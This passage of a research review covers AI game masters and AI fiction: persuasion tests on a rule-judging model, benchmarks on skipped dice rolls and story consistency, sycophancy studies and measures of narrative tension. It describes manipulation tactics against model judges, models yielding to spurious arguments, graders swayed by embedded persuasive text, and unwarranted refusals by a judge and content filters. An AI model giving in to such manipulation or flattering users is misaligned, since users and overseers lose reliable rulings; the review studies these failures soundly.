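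Berlaimont and colleagues tested the judge separately by trying to talk it into allowing forbidden actions. They used eleven tactics:

- begging
- joking
- claiming that other games allow the action
- adding a convenient backstory
- flattering the model
- playing down the breach
- inventing an emergency
- lying about the rules
- inserting text that marks the action as valid
- appealing to a higher authority
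- rewording the request

The researchers wrote ten prompts for each tactic and ran each one 20 times. The judge usually refused. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, complied much more often than Gemma 2, with 9 billion, so a larger model was not necessarily stricter.

This result is hard to reconcile with the experience of the six players who found the checks easy or rather easy to bypass. The two may differ because the test used fixed prompts, whereas a person can read the judge's objection and try again with a better excuse.

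The test also treats every approval as a mistake, which is debatable for some prompts. In the backstory example, the player says Razorg, an experienced thief, knows how to open simple locks without tools. Many human game masters would accept that as a reason to allow a roll. CriticaLLM's judge can only label the action valid or invalid, so the test counts a flat refusal as the right answer.

Some refusals were plainly wrong, and they restricted players without raising the stakes. The judge stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts have no physical body. It also stopped a female character from exploring alone because she was a girl, but let a male character do it.

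The researchers used Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini, which were old by 2026, and based their cost estimates on prices from May 2025. A current model might interpret players' intentions much more accurately and be harder to fool. A game using it would still need a way to turn a player's bad decision into a lasting loss, because the judge only determines what players may attempt.

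### Game masters that agree to everything

Jørgensen and colleagues' comparison of two versions of ChatRPG comes closer to testing whether players notice leniency. The first version relied on a long prompt to GPT-4, and the second added the narrator, the archivist and the combat tools. Twelve people, eleven of them men, played both versions, and the researchers balanced the order across the group.

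Many players described the first version as too permissive. One said that the second version let them try things, but its characters would not "just accept anything". This player also liked that the characters had motives of their own and no longer kept saying how cool the hero was. Another player felt that they had been guiding the game master in the first version, but that it guided them in the second.

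The permissive version also made characters fail for no good reason. When one player tried to kick a ball, the hero tripped. In combat, characters stumbled or injured themselves when the program couldn't identify a target, unless the player described the attack in great detail. A count of injuries would therefore have made the permissive version look harsh, even though players could not trace these injuries to any decision of their own.

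Players' sense of mastery rose from 0.68 to 2.33 (p = 0.004) on a questionnaire normally scored from −3 to 3. Autonomy rose only from 2.17 to 2.67, and agreement that the story adapted to the player rose from 1.42 to 2.27, but neither change was statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect if resistance makes success feel earned without giving players more freedom. However, the second version also had better memory and clearer rules, either of which could make players feel more competent. With fourteen comparisons and only twelve players, the study can't separate these explanations.

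The study also can't show how people react to losing, because the researchers gave participants a list of tasks that included fighting an enemy, defeating it and then restoring the character's health.

In some fights, OpenAI's content filters interrupted players' actions or the program's replies when descriptions became violent. Jørgensen and colleagues report that this broke the flow of play and reduced players' sense of agency. Such a filter can mute conflict regardless of what the narrating model would have written, so a tame fight doesn't always reflect the model's own tendencies.

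The most direct report of unearned success comes from an art project. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer's *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) describes a game they exhibited in Vienna for two months. Players travel back to 1936 to find out why a former student murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Visitors could choose one of five models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Chat, to narrate the story.

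The artists first let players type freely. In their own trials, many games turned into power fantasies in which the model counted every action as a success, however absurd. In one, the player started a revolution and overthrew the Austrian government single-handedly. The artists concluded that free text gave players too much leeway, and replaced the keyboard with four buttons for choosing among actions the model suggested.

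This observation is striking but anecdotal. The paper doesn't give the number of trial games or how often a reasonable referee would have ruled differently. The players were also the game's designers, who presumably wanted to see how far they could push it. They acknowledge that games like these can be fun.

Jahrmann and colleagues found that the story never ended by itself, so they limited each game to ten answers. One student tester said the countdown created a "sense of urgency", but nobody compared the game with an unlimited version. Still, a countdown is a simple way to create stakes, because every wasted question leaves fewer chances to solve the murder.

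The buttons did not make the consequences predictable. In some games the player could save Schlick, and in others the model never offered a choice that would. Jahrmann and colleagues call this "fluctuating agency". In an ordinary video game, players can repeat a level and work out which actions the rules allow. Here the options change on every attempt, so a player who fails to prevent the murder can't tell whether a better choice existed. The failure can therefore feel arbitrary, even if the rest of the story stays fully consistent with it.

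In *WhatELSE* (2025), a study of a tool for writing interactive stories, one participant killed a character while using the simpler comparison system, and the character reappeared several rounds later. The researchers attribute this to a lack of narrative planning. Undoing the death softened the story if the character was a friend, but not if it was an enemy.

### More freedom, but not more enjoyment

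These studies are small, and their players usually knew they were testing something new. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, ran a larger, randomised experiment in which 130 participants played a first-year student organising a campus culture week. Half typed whatever they liked to characters voiced by GPT-4.1-mini, and the other half picked from preset options and read scripted replies. The model played individual characters but did not run the whole game, so the results apply to AI game masters only indirectly.

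People who typed freely reported more autonomy, averaging 5.74 out of 7 against 5.07 in the scripted version. They also found the game more mentally demanding, by about 0.8 points, and rated it lower for usability (5.41 against 6.10) and trust (5.47 against 5.85). Ratings of overall experience did not differ significantly (5.65 for free text and 5.82 for scripted).

The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that autonomy was associated with a better experience, but that losses in usability and trust outweighed this benefit and kept the overall score from improving. The lack of a difference in that score is itself uncertain, because the answers that made it up were only borderline consistent with one another. Hsu and colleagues also changed two things at once, adding the model and replacing buttons with typing. Typing takes more effort than pressing a button even when a person is replying,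 so the model wasn't necessarily responsible for the extra load.

The experiment does help to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Players of the free-text version were less sure how to get the reply they expected and whether a character had understood them. This made the game more demanding, with no detectable benefit to enjoyment. Costikyan and Ely had in mind a different kind, uncertainty about what will happen in the game. If a player lies to a guard, the suspense comes from not knowing whether the guard will believe it. Not knowing whether the program recognized the statement as a lie adds only confusion, so unpredictable replies are a poor substitute for risk.

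Leniency can also come from the designer, as in Hsu and colleagues' game. In the friendship task, a character's liking for the player starts at 20, and the player needs 100 to win. The prompt suggests that the model change the score by between −5 and +15 after each message. One of the highest-scoring remarks can therefore make up for three of the lowest-scoring, and six of the highest-scoring are enough to win. In the paper's example, the player tells a character that she looks beautiful and asks whether she is popular, and she says she is blushing. Because the scoring already favours the player, not all of that warmth should be attributed to preference training.

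Players couldn't really lose. Tasks ended with successes such as winning a character's friendship or getting a budget approved, and every participant finished all seven. Even so, players in both groups most often felt that the characters were really present during the budget negotiation (17 of 65 with the model, 19 of 65 with the script). Their most common explanation was that it felt like playing with real people. In that task a character starts out unwilling to give the player something, which suggests that resistance can make a character more convincing. The scripted version did at least as well, so the resistance didn't need a language model.

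### Different ideas of agency

Players can change where an AI story goes. In *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative* (Peng, Quaye and colleagues, 2024), 28 gamers investigated a mystery with a fixed premise by talking freely to characters voiced by GPT-4. GPT-4 then converted the game logs into graphs of story events. Players had created events that were not in the original narrative, and those who created the most tended to enjoy games about discovery, exploration and experimentation.

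This is good evidence that the players had some influence, but not much evidence about stakes. A suspect who attacks the player and a suspect who confesses for no reason could both appear in the graph as new events. To study softening, someone would have to check whether the events made things easier or harder for the player.

Softening characters' resistance can even raise scores on measures of agency. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as the player's power to cause meaningful changes in how characters react, and gives the example of a player who tries to extract a secret. If the character reveals it at the first polite request, the player has still had an effect, so by that standard a villain who can be talked out of anything gives the player plenty of agency. A good measure would also account for whether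 the character had a believable reason to change.

One system lets a model revise the planned plot every five steps to suit the player's behaviour. Each revision had to be limited to one plot point, because the model tended to change the story so much that it no longer fitted the original. Accommodating the player can evidently conflict with keeping a threat in place.

People who write interactive stories may judge agency differently from players. In *Elsewise*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people with backgrounds in game design, software or art to write interactive stories with two tools. One, also called Elsewise, showed them how many simulated playthroughs diverged. The other let them test the story only by playing it themselves. Participants felt better able to anticipate players' stories with Elsewise (a median of 6 out of 7, against 3.5). With both tools, they rated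 the agency in their own stories at a median of only 4, even though a player could type anything.

Several participants in Wang and colleagues' study said they judged player agency against the storylines they had planned. One pictured the rules they had written as a branching tree and asked how much freedom it would give a player. Another pointed out that a player can chat endlessly without advancing the plot. Players can't see the author's rules, so they might feel freer than the author expects, or might discover after an hour that nothing they do matters. Wang and colleagues argue that authors' and players' views of agency may differ considerably, but they did not measure the difference because a language model simulated the players.

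An example in their paper shows how the two views could conflict. A children's author writes about a duckling and a bullying goose, and wants to teach that courage is rewarded. In simulated playthroughs, the duckling can become happy without courage by moving to another pond with plenty of food. The author then adds a rule that the duckling must stay, which restores the confrontation. From the author's point of view, the story now has stakes, but a player who thought of leaving would find that the game doesn't allow a sensible plan.

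### Friendly game masters

There is also evidence that players like friendly game masters. In *Dungeons, Dragons, and Emotions* (You, Taveekitworachai and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT ran a role-playing game in different roles, and the researchers measured players' emotions before and after. Two of the roles affected positive emotions, Role 2 most strongly. The researchers conclude that such game masters could improve some people's mental well-being. *How LLMs are Shaping the Future of Virtual Reality* (Özkaya, Berrezueta-Guzman and Wagner, 2025) summarises the study as showing that players respond better to friendly and cooperative game masters.

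The finding fits the earlier experiments in which many people enjoyed easy wins. Someone who plays to relax may prefer a warm narrator to a stern one, and a company that measured players' mood at the end of each session would have a reason to provide a warm one.

A game master can be friendly without being lenient. A cheerful human game master can explain the odds, sympathise after a bad roll and still let the character die. The study by You and colleagues measured emotion with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, which doesn't establish leniency either. Its positive items include feeling excited, alert and determined, so a frightening fight might raise those scores as much as a kind word would.

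Hostile characters can please players too. Özkaya and colleagues describe an experiment by Marincioni and colleagues in which a language model gave the characters in a mystery game different emotions. Players often reacted positively to negative emotions, and some felt grateful towards angry characters. So it is hard to judge how gentle a story was from the player's mood.

In *It depends on where AI is used* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in games, players disagreed about whether AI should adjust a game's difficulty to help them. Some thought it would spare less skilled players frustration and stop them from giving up. Others complained that it would disrupt the rhythm of the game and spoil their planned strategies. For example, someone who has spent an hour preparing an ambush may not want the enemy to become weaker halfway through, even if that makes victory more likely.

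### What the studies could have detected

| Study | Who played | Softening it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Berlaimont and colleagues | 9 experienced role-players | Forbidden actions that the judge allowed; weak opponents, from one question |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | 12 players, each using two versions | Unearned success and overly compliant characters, from interviews |
| Jahrmann and colleagues | The designers, in trial games | Unearned success, but without a count |
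| *WhatELSE* | Users of two story systems | An undone consequence, in one reported case |
| Hsu and colleagues | 130 players in two groups | None directly |
| Peng and colleagues | 28 gamers | None directly |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 authors, with simulated players | None directly |
| You and colleagues | Players of ChatGPT in several roles | None directly |

None of these studies measured muted conflict by comparing how a model and a person narrated the same outcome. There is the most evidence for unearned success, but it comes mainly from interviews and anecdotes. Testing for it properly requires a rulebook and a set of actions with known rulings, as in the *Call of Cthulhu* test by Chen and colleagues.

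An experiment on the value of failure would need to control what these studies left to the model. The same model could narrate the same adventure for everyone, while code gave some players an even chance of success on risky actions and others a 90% chance. Half of each group could keep their injuries for the rest of the game, and the other half could recover after each scene. Researchers could then compare how tense players felt, how much they enjoyed the game and whether they came back the following week. Luo and colleagues list sustained adaptation during play among the areas of game AI where evidence is less established. The length of the test also matters because a permanent injury has little time to affect play in a game of five or ten turns.

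## Tests of whether AI game masters enforce rules and consequences

Players who complain that an AI game master let everything succeed rarely know how often a fair referee would have ruled differently. Researchers can check this for narrow questions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers. In 2026, researchers published one benchmark on when a game master should call for dice and another on whether it keeps the facts of a long story consistent.

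### Does this action need a roll?

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues released CoC-Seduce, a *Call of Cthulhu* test. It covers only the decision whether an action needs a dice roll, whereas Berlaimont and colleagues' judge accepts or rejects actions outright.

Each case contains a "scenario truth", which the model must treat as objective reality, and a statement by the player. In one case, rain has made the roof tiles of a magistrate's compound slick, and a wide gap above a rocky courtyard separates the character from a teahouse balcony. The player announces the jump in one of four ways:

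- **Neutral:** The character takes a running start and tries to jump.
- **Claimed expertise:** The character is an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases, who can easily clear the gap.
- **Spurious logic:** Rainwater creates surface tension, so planting both feet at 45 degrees produces "hydraulic friction" and doubles the distance.
- **Risk left out:** The character successfully leaps across.

The tiles are equally wet in all four versions, so the right answer is always a roll.

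GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the 5,376 cases, which cover 16 skills in four settings. Of these, 4,608 need a roll (1,152 risky situations, each phrased in four ways), and 768 describe routine actions that don't. Chen and colleagues left out social skills because the right ruling is more subjective, so the test can't show whether a guard gives in too easily to flattery.

A *false pass* occurs when the model resolves an action without a roll that the rules require. A *false check* is the opposite error, a demand for a roll on a routine action. Chen and colleagues tested 22 models, with these error rates in percent:

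| Model | Neutral | Claimed expertise | Spurious logic | Risk left out | All false passes | False checks | Overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69 | 5.64 | 3.04 | 2.00 | 2.84 | 0.26 | 2.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 9.42 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 0.13 | 3.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04 | 2.79 | 9.67 | 2.36 | 3.95 | 0.00 | 3.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.39 | 1.91 | 11.83 | 3.65 | 4.69 | 0.00 | 4.02 |
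| Qwen3-Max | 0.17 | 10.59 | 8.77 | 1.56 | 5.27 | 0.00 | 4.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.17 | 2.17 | 9.03 | 6.42 | 5.45 | 0.00 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.69 | 1.65 | 17.30 | 2.78 | 5.60 | 0.00 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.22 | 9.98 | 9.90 | 2.95 | 6.01 | 0.65 | 5.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.56 | 5.03 | 11.63 | 6.42 | 6.66 | 0.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.12 | 4.34 | 12.50 | 8.33 | 7.57 | 0.00 | 6.49 |
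| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69 | 18.92 | 11.28 | 1.91 | 8.20 | 0.13 | 7.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 4.08 | 5.30 | 16.23 | 7.38 | 8.25 | 0.13 | 7.09 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.04 | 5.30 | 17.97 | 6.77 | 8.27 | 0.00 | 7.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 5.21 | 19.53 | 6.08 | 8.38 | 0.00 | 7.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.30 | 7.47 | 16.75 | 7.99 | 8.88 | 0.26 | 7.65 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09 | 16.67 | 21.70 | 1.39 | 9.96 | 0.26 | 8.58 |
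| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.90 | 10.16 | 22.57 | 10.68 | 12.33 | 0.00 | 10.57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5.56 | 14.15 | 19.53 | 11.55 | 12.70 | 0.00 | 10.88 |
| GPT-5 | 9.90 | 13.28 | 27.52 | 16.23 | 16.73 | 0.00 | 14.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.03 | 24.65 | 32.12 | 9.81 | 17.90 | 0.00 | 15.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.41 | 25.61 | 23.61 | 15.28 | 19.23 | 0.00 | 16.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33 | 19.01 | 43.14 | 14.32 | 21.20 | 0.00 | 18.17 |
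| **Average** | 3.63 | 9.58 | 17.05 | 6.78 | 9.26 | 0.08 | 7.95 |

The four phrasing columns cover only cases that need a roll. The overall failure rate also includes routine cases, so it is lower than the false-pass rate.

The player's phrasing made a large difference. GPT-5.4 skipped 8.33% of required rolls when the player spoke neutrally and 43.14% when the player cited bad physics. Newer models were not reliably stricter. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 did better than both, with an overall failure rate of 7.18%. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, failed in 3.11% of cases. The two models built to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did no better than related models.

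The average also depends on which model wrote the cases. Models failed 17.00% of the cases written by Gemini but only 2.11% of those written by GPT-5.4. Persuasive wording explains only part of this gap, because the models also skipped more rolls in Gemini's neutral versions (6.71%, compared with 0.34% in GPT-5.4's). Some of Gemini's situations may have been less clearly dangerous, in which case a human game master might also have skipped the roll. Cases written by a different author could therefore have produced an average much higher or lower than 9.26%.

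### Do the errors favour the player?

Taken at face value, almost all the errors are false passes. Across the 22 models, the rates amount to about 9,400 false passes in roughly 101,000 rulings on risky actions, and 14 false checks in nearly 17,000 rulings on routine ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically biased toward leniency.

The comparison is uneven because the routine cases were much easier. The instructions for writing them excluded obstacles, opponents and hazards, so only a very cautious model would have demanded a roll. A fairer comparison would include borderline actions on both sides, such as climbing a sturdy but tall ladder.

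None of the players insists that an easy task is dangerous, so the test can't distinguish a lenient model from one that accepts whatever players say. The second kind would require a roll even for walking downstairs if a nervous player insisted it was dangerous.

The scoring also counts automatic failures as false passes. Under the instructions, impossible actions fail automatically, without a roll. If a model dismisses hydraulic friction as nonsense and rules that the character falls into the courtyard, the benchmark records a false pass because the model skipped the roll, though few players would call that ruling lenient. The short reasons the models gave could be used to separate automatic successes from automatic failures, but the published rates combine them.

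Even so, automatic failures probably don't explain most of the errors. The scenarios describe difficult actions rather than impossible ones. Claims of expertise also raised the average false-pass rate from 3.63% to 9.58%, and such claims give a model no reason to treat an action as impossible. The bias toward the player is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### What the rate could mean over a session

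Suppose a session includes ten actions that need a roll, and the game master skips each roll with a probability of 9.26%. The chance that it skips at least one is

$$1-(1-0.0926)^{10}\approx 0.62$$

This 62% is only illustrative, partly because the benchmark gives the four phrasings equal weight, while real players don't use them equally often. The result is 31% with the average rate for neutral phrasing and 85% with the rate for spurious logic. A player also uses one model rather than an average of 22, and the same calculation gives 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% for GPT-5.4.

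The formula also assumes that rulings are independent, but in a real game they probably aren't. The model's earlier rulings remain in the conversation, so one skipped roll could lead to another. Skipped rolls would then cluster in some sessions, and fewer than 62% of sessions would contain any.

A skipped roll matters more when more is at stake. Few players would make up physics to get out of a roll for searching a desk, but many might do it to get out of one that could end in a fatal fall. If players argue hardest when their characters are in the most danger, a small share of skipped rolls could remove a large share of the risk.

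### Persuaded, or eager to please?

Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy is the cause, but they tested only fully trained assistants. Checking this would require running the same cases on a base model and on the model after each later stage of training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophancy in general across training stages in three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), using three benchmarks about factual questions, opinions and personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

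The factual benchmark most resembles arguing with a game master. A user challenges a correct answer, first simply and then with claims of authority, justifications and citations. The score is how often the model abandons the correct answer. The three base models scored between 59% and 78%, higher than their finished versions. So a model can yield to a bad argument without having been trained on human preferences.

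Other evidence conflicts with this. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which base models largely kept their correct answers when challenged without an argument, while post-trained models gave them up. The two results may be compatible if base models yield to arguments but not to mere disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a similar conflict in older work, where one team found sycophancy in pretrained models but a later test on OpenAI's base models did not. None of these studies involved games. Yang and colleagues also note that stronger models generated much of the fine-tuning data, so preference training could have influenced the small models indirectly.

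The differences between phrasings suggest that models treat bad arguments as evidence about the world. Spurious logic worked more than four times as often as neutral phrasing, even though the player wants to get across the gap in all four versions. Announcing success, the most direct way to state that wish, raised the average only to 6.78%. If models skipped rolls only to please the player, the phrasing should make little difference.

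Persuasive language can sway models outside games too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models as graders of mathematics solutions, and all 14 gave wrong solutions higher scores when persuasive language was embedded in them. A grader has no story to keep enjoyable, but in a game, a model inclined to please the player might still bend a rule only when spurious logic gives it an excuse. Researchers could test this by having a rival player make the argument. A model that responds only to the argument should let the rival's jump succeed just as easily, even when this ruins the first player's plans.

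False-pass rates range from 2.84% to 21.20% across the 22 models, which also makes a single cause less likely. All 22 are finished models whose developers wanted them to be helpful, so the spread means that post-training in general doesn't make a model a poor referee. Specific post-training choices might, but Chen and colleagues found no explanation for the differences between model families.

Each case is also a single ruling with no story around it. A game master that has narrated a character's adventures for three hours may be less likely to put that character at risk, or it may be stricter because the story has established how dangerous the roof is.

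### Keeping a long story straight

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) made interactive stories from 100 film synopses to test what happens over many turns. Each story has a list of starting facts, a sequence of plot steps and a set of "commitments", or rules about how the story may develop. In *Iron Man*, for example, terrorists must capture Tony Stark before he can build his armour.

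One model narrated, and another played the film character as a difficult player who stayed inside the story but tried to skip ahead or make accusations without evidence. After each reply, an auditing model checked for contradictions and updated the list of facts. A game ended at the first confirmed contradiction, when the story had met all its required goals, or after 100 turns.

The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its games. It lasted 32.9 turns on average, compared with 2.9 for Kimi-K2.5, the weakest of the six models. The most common problem was contradicted facts, which occurred in 40% to 68% of games, depending on the model. The models also revealed secrets early, rewrote players' actions and blocked actions without explanation.

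Many of the examples that Ma and colleagues describe leave the player worse off:

- In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, an inflated raft is suddenly flat.
- In *Casino Royale*, the player points out two suspects to security, and the narrator replies that both have vanished.
- In *From Russia with Love*, the player sends a message, but the narrator has the character delete it unsent.
- In *Predator*, the player starts a self-destruct sequence and an escape pod, and neither works, for no stated reason.

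A narrator biased only toward pleasing the player would have let these actions succeed. The examples show that models lose track of a story for reasons unrelated to leniency. The researchers chose the examples to illustrate types of failure, so they aren't evidence of how often errors hurt the player.

The instructions may account for some of the rewriting and blocking. They ranked reaching the next plot step above carrying out the player's wishes, and prohibited erasing consequences just because the player's wording implied they were gone. The narrator contradicted established facts even though it received the current list of them every turn. In the first version of ChatRPG, by contrast, contradictions arose because early events dropped out of the text that the model could use.

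Two further experiments with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, help distinguish poor record-keeping from giving in to the player. In one, the player cooperated with the story. In the other, the player was difficult again, but the narrator used HiAgent, a system that organises its memory of the story.

| GPT-4o-mini as narrator | Difficult player | Cooperative player | Difficult player, with HiAgent |
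|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in turns | 22.2 | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| Games with a contradicted fact | 60% | 56% | 59% |
| Games with a broken commitment | 26% | 9% | 4% |
| Games with a mishandled player action | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Games that reached 100 turns | 3% | 19% | 3% |

Games with the cooperative player lasted about twice as long, so the number of errors per turn is more informative than the share of games with errors. When the player wasn't trying to get around the rules, contradicted facts fell from about 2.7 to 1.2 per 100 turns, and broken commitments fell from about 1.2 to 0.2. Pressure from the player thus seems to cause most of the broken commitments, which often involve skipping ahead in the plot, but only about half of the contradicted facts.

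Better memory also sharply reduced broken commitments, so at least some of them came from losing track of the plot. But it barely changed the share of games with a contradicted fact. Many more games ended because the narrator mishandled the player's action. Ma and colleagues think HiAgent's summaries dropped the details of what players had just done. The games also ran longer, which left more time for such errors.

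The task can be done. In a pilot based on *Iron Man*, a human narrator handled 19 difficult actions and reached all 13 plot steps without a contradiction. Five of the six models failed on that film within four turns, and GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but reached only one plot step. The comparison covers a single film, and the models date from 2024 to early 2026.

### Forgetting that looks like leniency

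Models also make such mistakes when no player is trying to persuade them. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, had models run games with explicit conditions for each event and used ordinary code to check whether events and scores followed the rules. The simulated player picked at random from three suggested actions. The most accurate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still made a rule error in nearly a quarter of rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the highest scores for interesting narration but ran only 11% of rounds without an error, so interesting narration is not evidence that a model applies the rules reliably.

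Newer models still struggle with harder versions of this task. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the response of software, games and other environments to an action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% of 1,632 tasks right. Across all the models, success fell from 42.3% to 11.4% when the event that decided the answer was more than 40 turns back. Distance may not be the cause, because many of the long tasks also required models to track far more hidden information. The gap disappeared when tasks built in the same way were compared.

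In one of their examples, a crafting game refused an attempt to craft an item because earlier turns had used up a quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed, which was plausible for the action on its own but ignored a limit set eleven turns earlier. The same mistake in a role-playing game would have given the player an item the rules didn't allow, and the player might well have blamed the model's tendency to grant requests rather than its failure to apply the earlier limit.

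The models in *GlobeBench* showed little general bias against rejecting actions. On tasks built in the same way, they were slightly better at predicting errors and refusals than at predicting successful actions.

Forgetting can therefore favour the player even when the AI has no tendency to please. A locked door, an empty quiver or a broken leg limits what a character can normally do, and a game master has to keep track of it to refuse an action. If the game master forgets the broken leg, the natural continuation of "I run for the train" is that the character runs. Forgetting a character's advantages should instead hurt the player.

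A researcher could test for leniency in a way that none of these benchmarks does, by giving a character a wound and a useful item in the same scene, mentioning both equally often, and checking some turns later which of them still affects the story. If the wound stopped mattering sooner than the item, even when the prompt listed both every turn, that would suggest leniency rather than forgetting. Ma and colleagues have released their data and code, so someone could also sort the contradictions in their games by whether each one helped or hurt the player. The results would affect the choice of remedy, because storing injuries in code helps with forgetting but not with leniency.

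## How AI stories differ from human ones in tension, endings and villains

In a game, a model may spare a character because the player argues for it. A short story written from a single prompt has no player, so if its conflict is still mild, something else must be the cause. Researchers can also compare a model's story with one that a person wrote in the same genre or from the same premise, while the game studies had no human baseline for muted conflict.

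People who find AI fiction too gentle tend to complain that it lacks tension, ends happily and has feeble villains. These faults can occur separately. *Romeo and Juliet* ends unhappily, but its prologue reveals that the lovers will die. A farce may keep its audience guessing until the last minute, yet end happily and have no villain. Researchers have measured the three faults in different ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

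### Predicting the ending a hundred times

Narrative tension is sustained uncertainty about an outcome that matters. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measure the uncertainty with a method they call 100-Endings, which works as follows:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and stops after nearly every one, starting when 10% of the text has gone by and finishing at 99%.
2. At each stop, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and predicts how it will end. It does this 100 times independently, with a randomness setting high enough to make the predictions vary.
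3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the rest of the real story and decides whether they match.
4. The share of predictions that miss is the score for that sentence, which the researchers call the no-rate. If 85 of the 100 miss, it is 0.85. The story's score is the average over all the stops.

One example is John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a husband walks an attractive guest home while his wife stays behind with a cold. The reader wonders whether he will start an affair. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong. In one, the husband pulls the guest towards him, but in Updike's story nothing happens and he leaves.

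Sui and colleagues applied the method to *New Yorker* fiction from 1945 to 2019, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten models then ranked highest on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. EQ-Bench uses another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to score each story on 22 criteria.

| | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story (amateur) | StoryStar (amateur) | Ten leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
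| Stories scored with 100-Endings | 261 | 100 | 100 | 320 |
| Average miss rate | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.630 |
| Miss rate in the last fifth | 0.607 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.215 |
| EQ-Bench score, out of 100 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 81.9 |

The gap is largest late in the story. In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, about six in ten predictions are still wrong, compared with about two in ten for a model's story. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote a romance about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. The owner is unimpressed, and the outcome stays fairly open until she invites him into the back room for tea, 64% of the way through. The share of wrong predictions then drops to 29% and keeps falling, although the prompt asked for an ambiguous ending.

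The rubric reverses the ranking, putting the models above the *New Yorker*. Eight of its criteria relate closely to tension, though none measures it directly. One of the eight penalises endings more cheerful than the story warrants. The models also score higher on those eight, by 80.8 to 78.4. Sui and colleagues conclude that the rubric rewards fluent, complete prose but does not capture how a story manages what the reader knows.

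The models' lead on the rubric is small, however. Only 53 *New Yorker* stories fell within the length range used for that comparison, and their average has a margin of error of about four points, so the two groups may be tied. Even a tie would be odd, because the same judge placed the magazine's stories far above the amateurs'.

### What the miss rate measures

The miss rate can be high because the hundred predictions disagree, or because they agree on an ending that doesn't happen. If half predict that a hostage will live and half that the hostage will die, the miss rate is 0.5 whatever happens, and suspense is at its highest in the model by Ely and colleagues. If all 100 predict a wedding and the bride dies, the miss rate is 1, but a reader who shared those expectations was surprised by the death without having felt any suspense before it.

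A check by Sui and colleagues suggests that this matters. Two AI judges rated how varied the sets of predictions were, from 1 to 5. One judge gave the sets for *New Yorker* stories 3.04 and those for AI stories 2.98, and the other gave both 3.92. The predictions were about equally varied for both kinds of story, but those for AI stories came true more often. The idea that professional authors surprise readers more fits this result at least as well as the idea that they keep readers in more suspense.

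The miss rate also doesn't measure stakes. Sui and colleagues generated a second version of the bookshop romance by having the model plan it first. It ends with the owner noticing an error in her ledger and pausing before she corrects it. The miss rate stays above 0.85 for most of the story because few people would predict a bookkeeping mistake, but the mistake puts nobody in danger. Much literary fiction ends on small, oblique events like this. A game master could use similar events to get a high miss rate without putting the hero at risk.

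Sui and colleagues call unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for tension, since an unpredictable story can be merely chaotic. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, gives a reason to doubt that it is necessary. Readers of a romance know from the start that the couple will end up together. In *Pride and Prejudice*, they wonder how two people who dislike each other could change enough to marry. A model that predicted the marriage from the first chapter would score the novel as fairly predictable, though readers find plenty of tension in it.

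Length explains some of the gap between the *New Yorker* and the models. About four fifths of the AI stories had fewer than 1,800 words, compared with about one in eight of the magazine's, and longer *New Yorker* stories tend to be harder to predict. Among stories of roughly 1,070 to 1,790 words, the late miss rate was 0.325 for the *New Yorker* and 0.222 for the models, a gap of 0.10 compared with 0.39 overall. In that range, the models did slightly better than the StoryStar amateurs (0.202). In the next range, up to about 3,100 words, the *New Yorker* was well ahead, by 0.551 to 0.295. So a difference remains after allowing for length, but the overall figures exaggerate it for very short stories.

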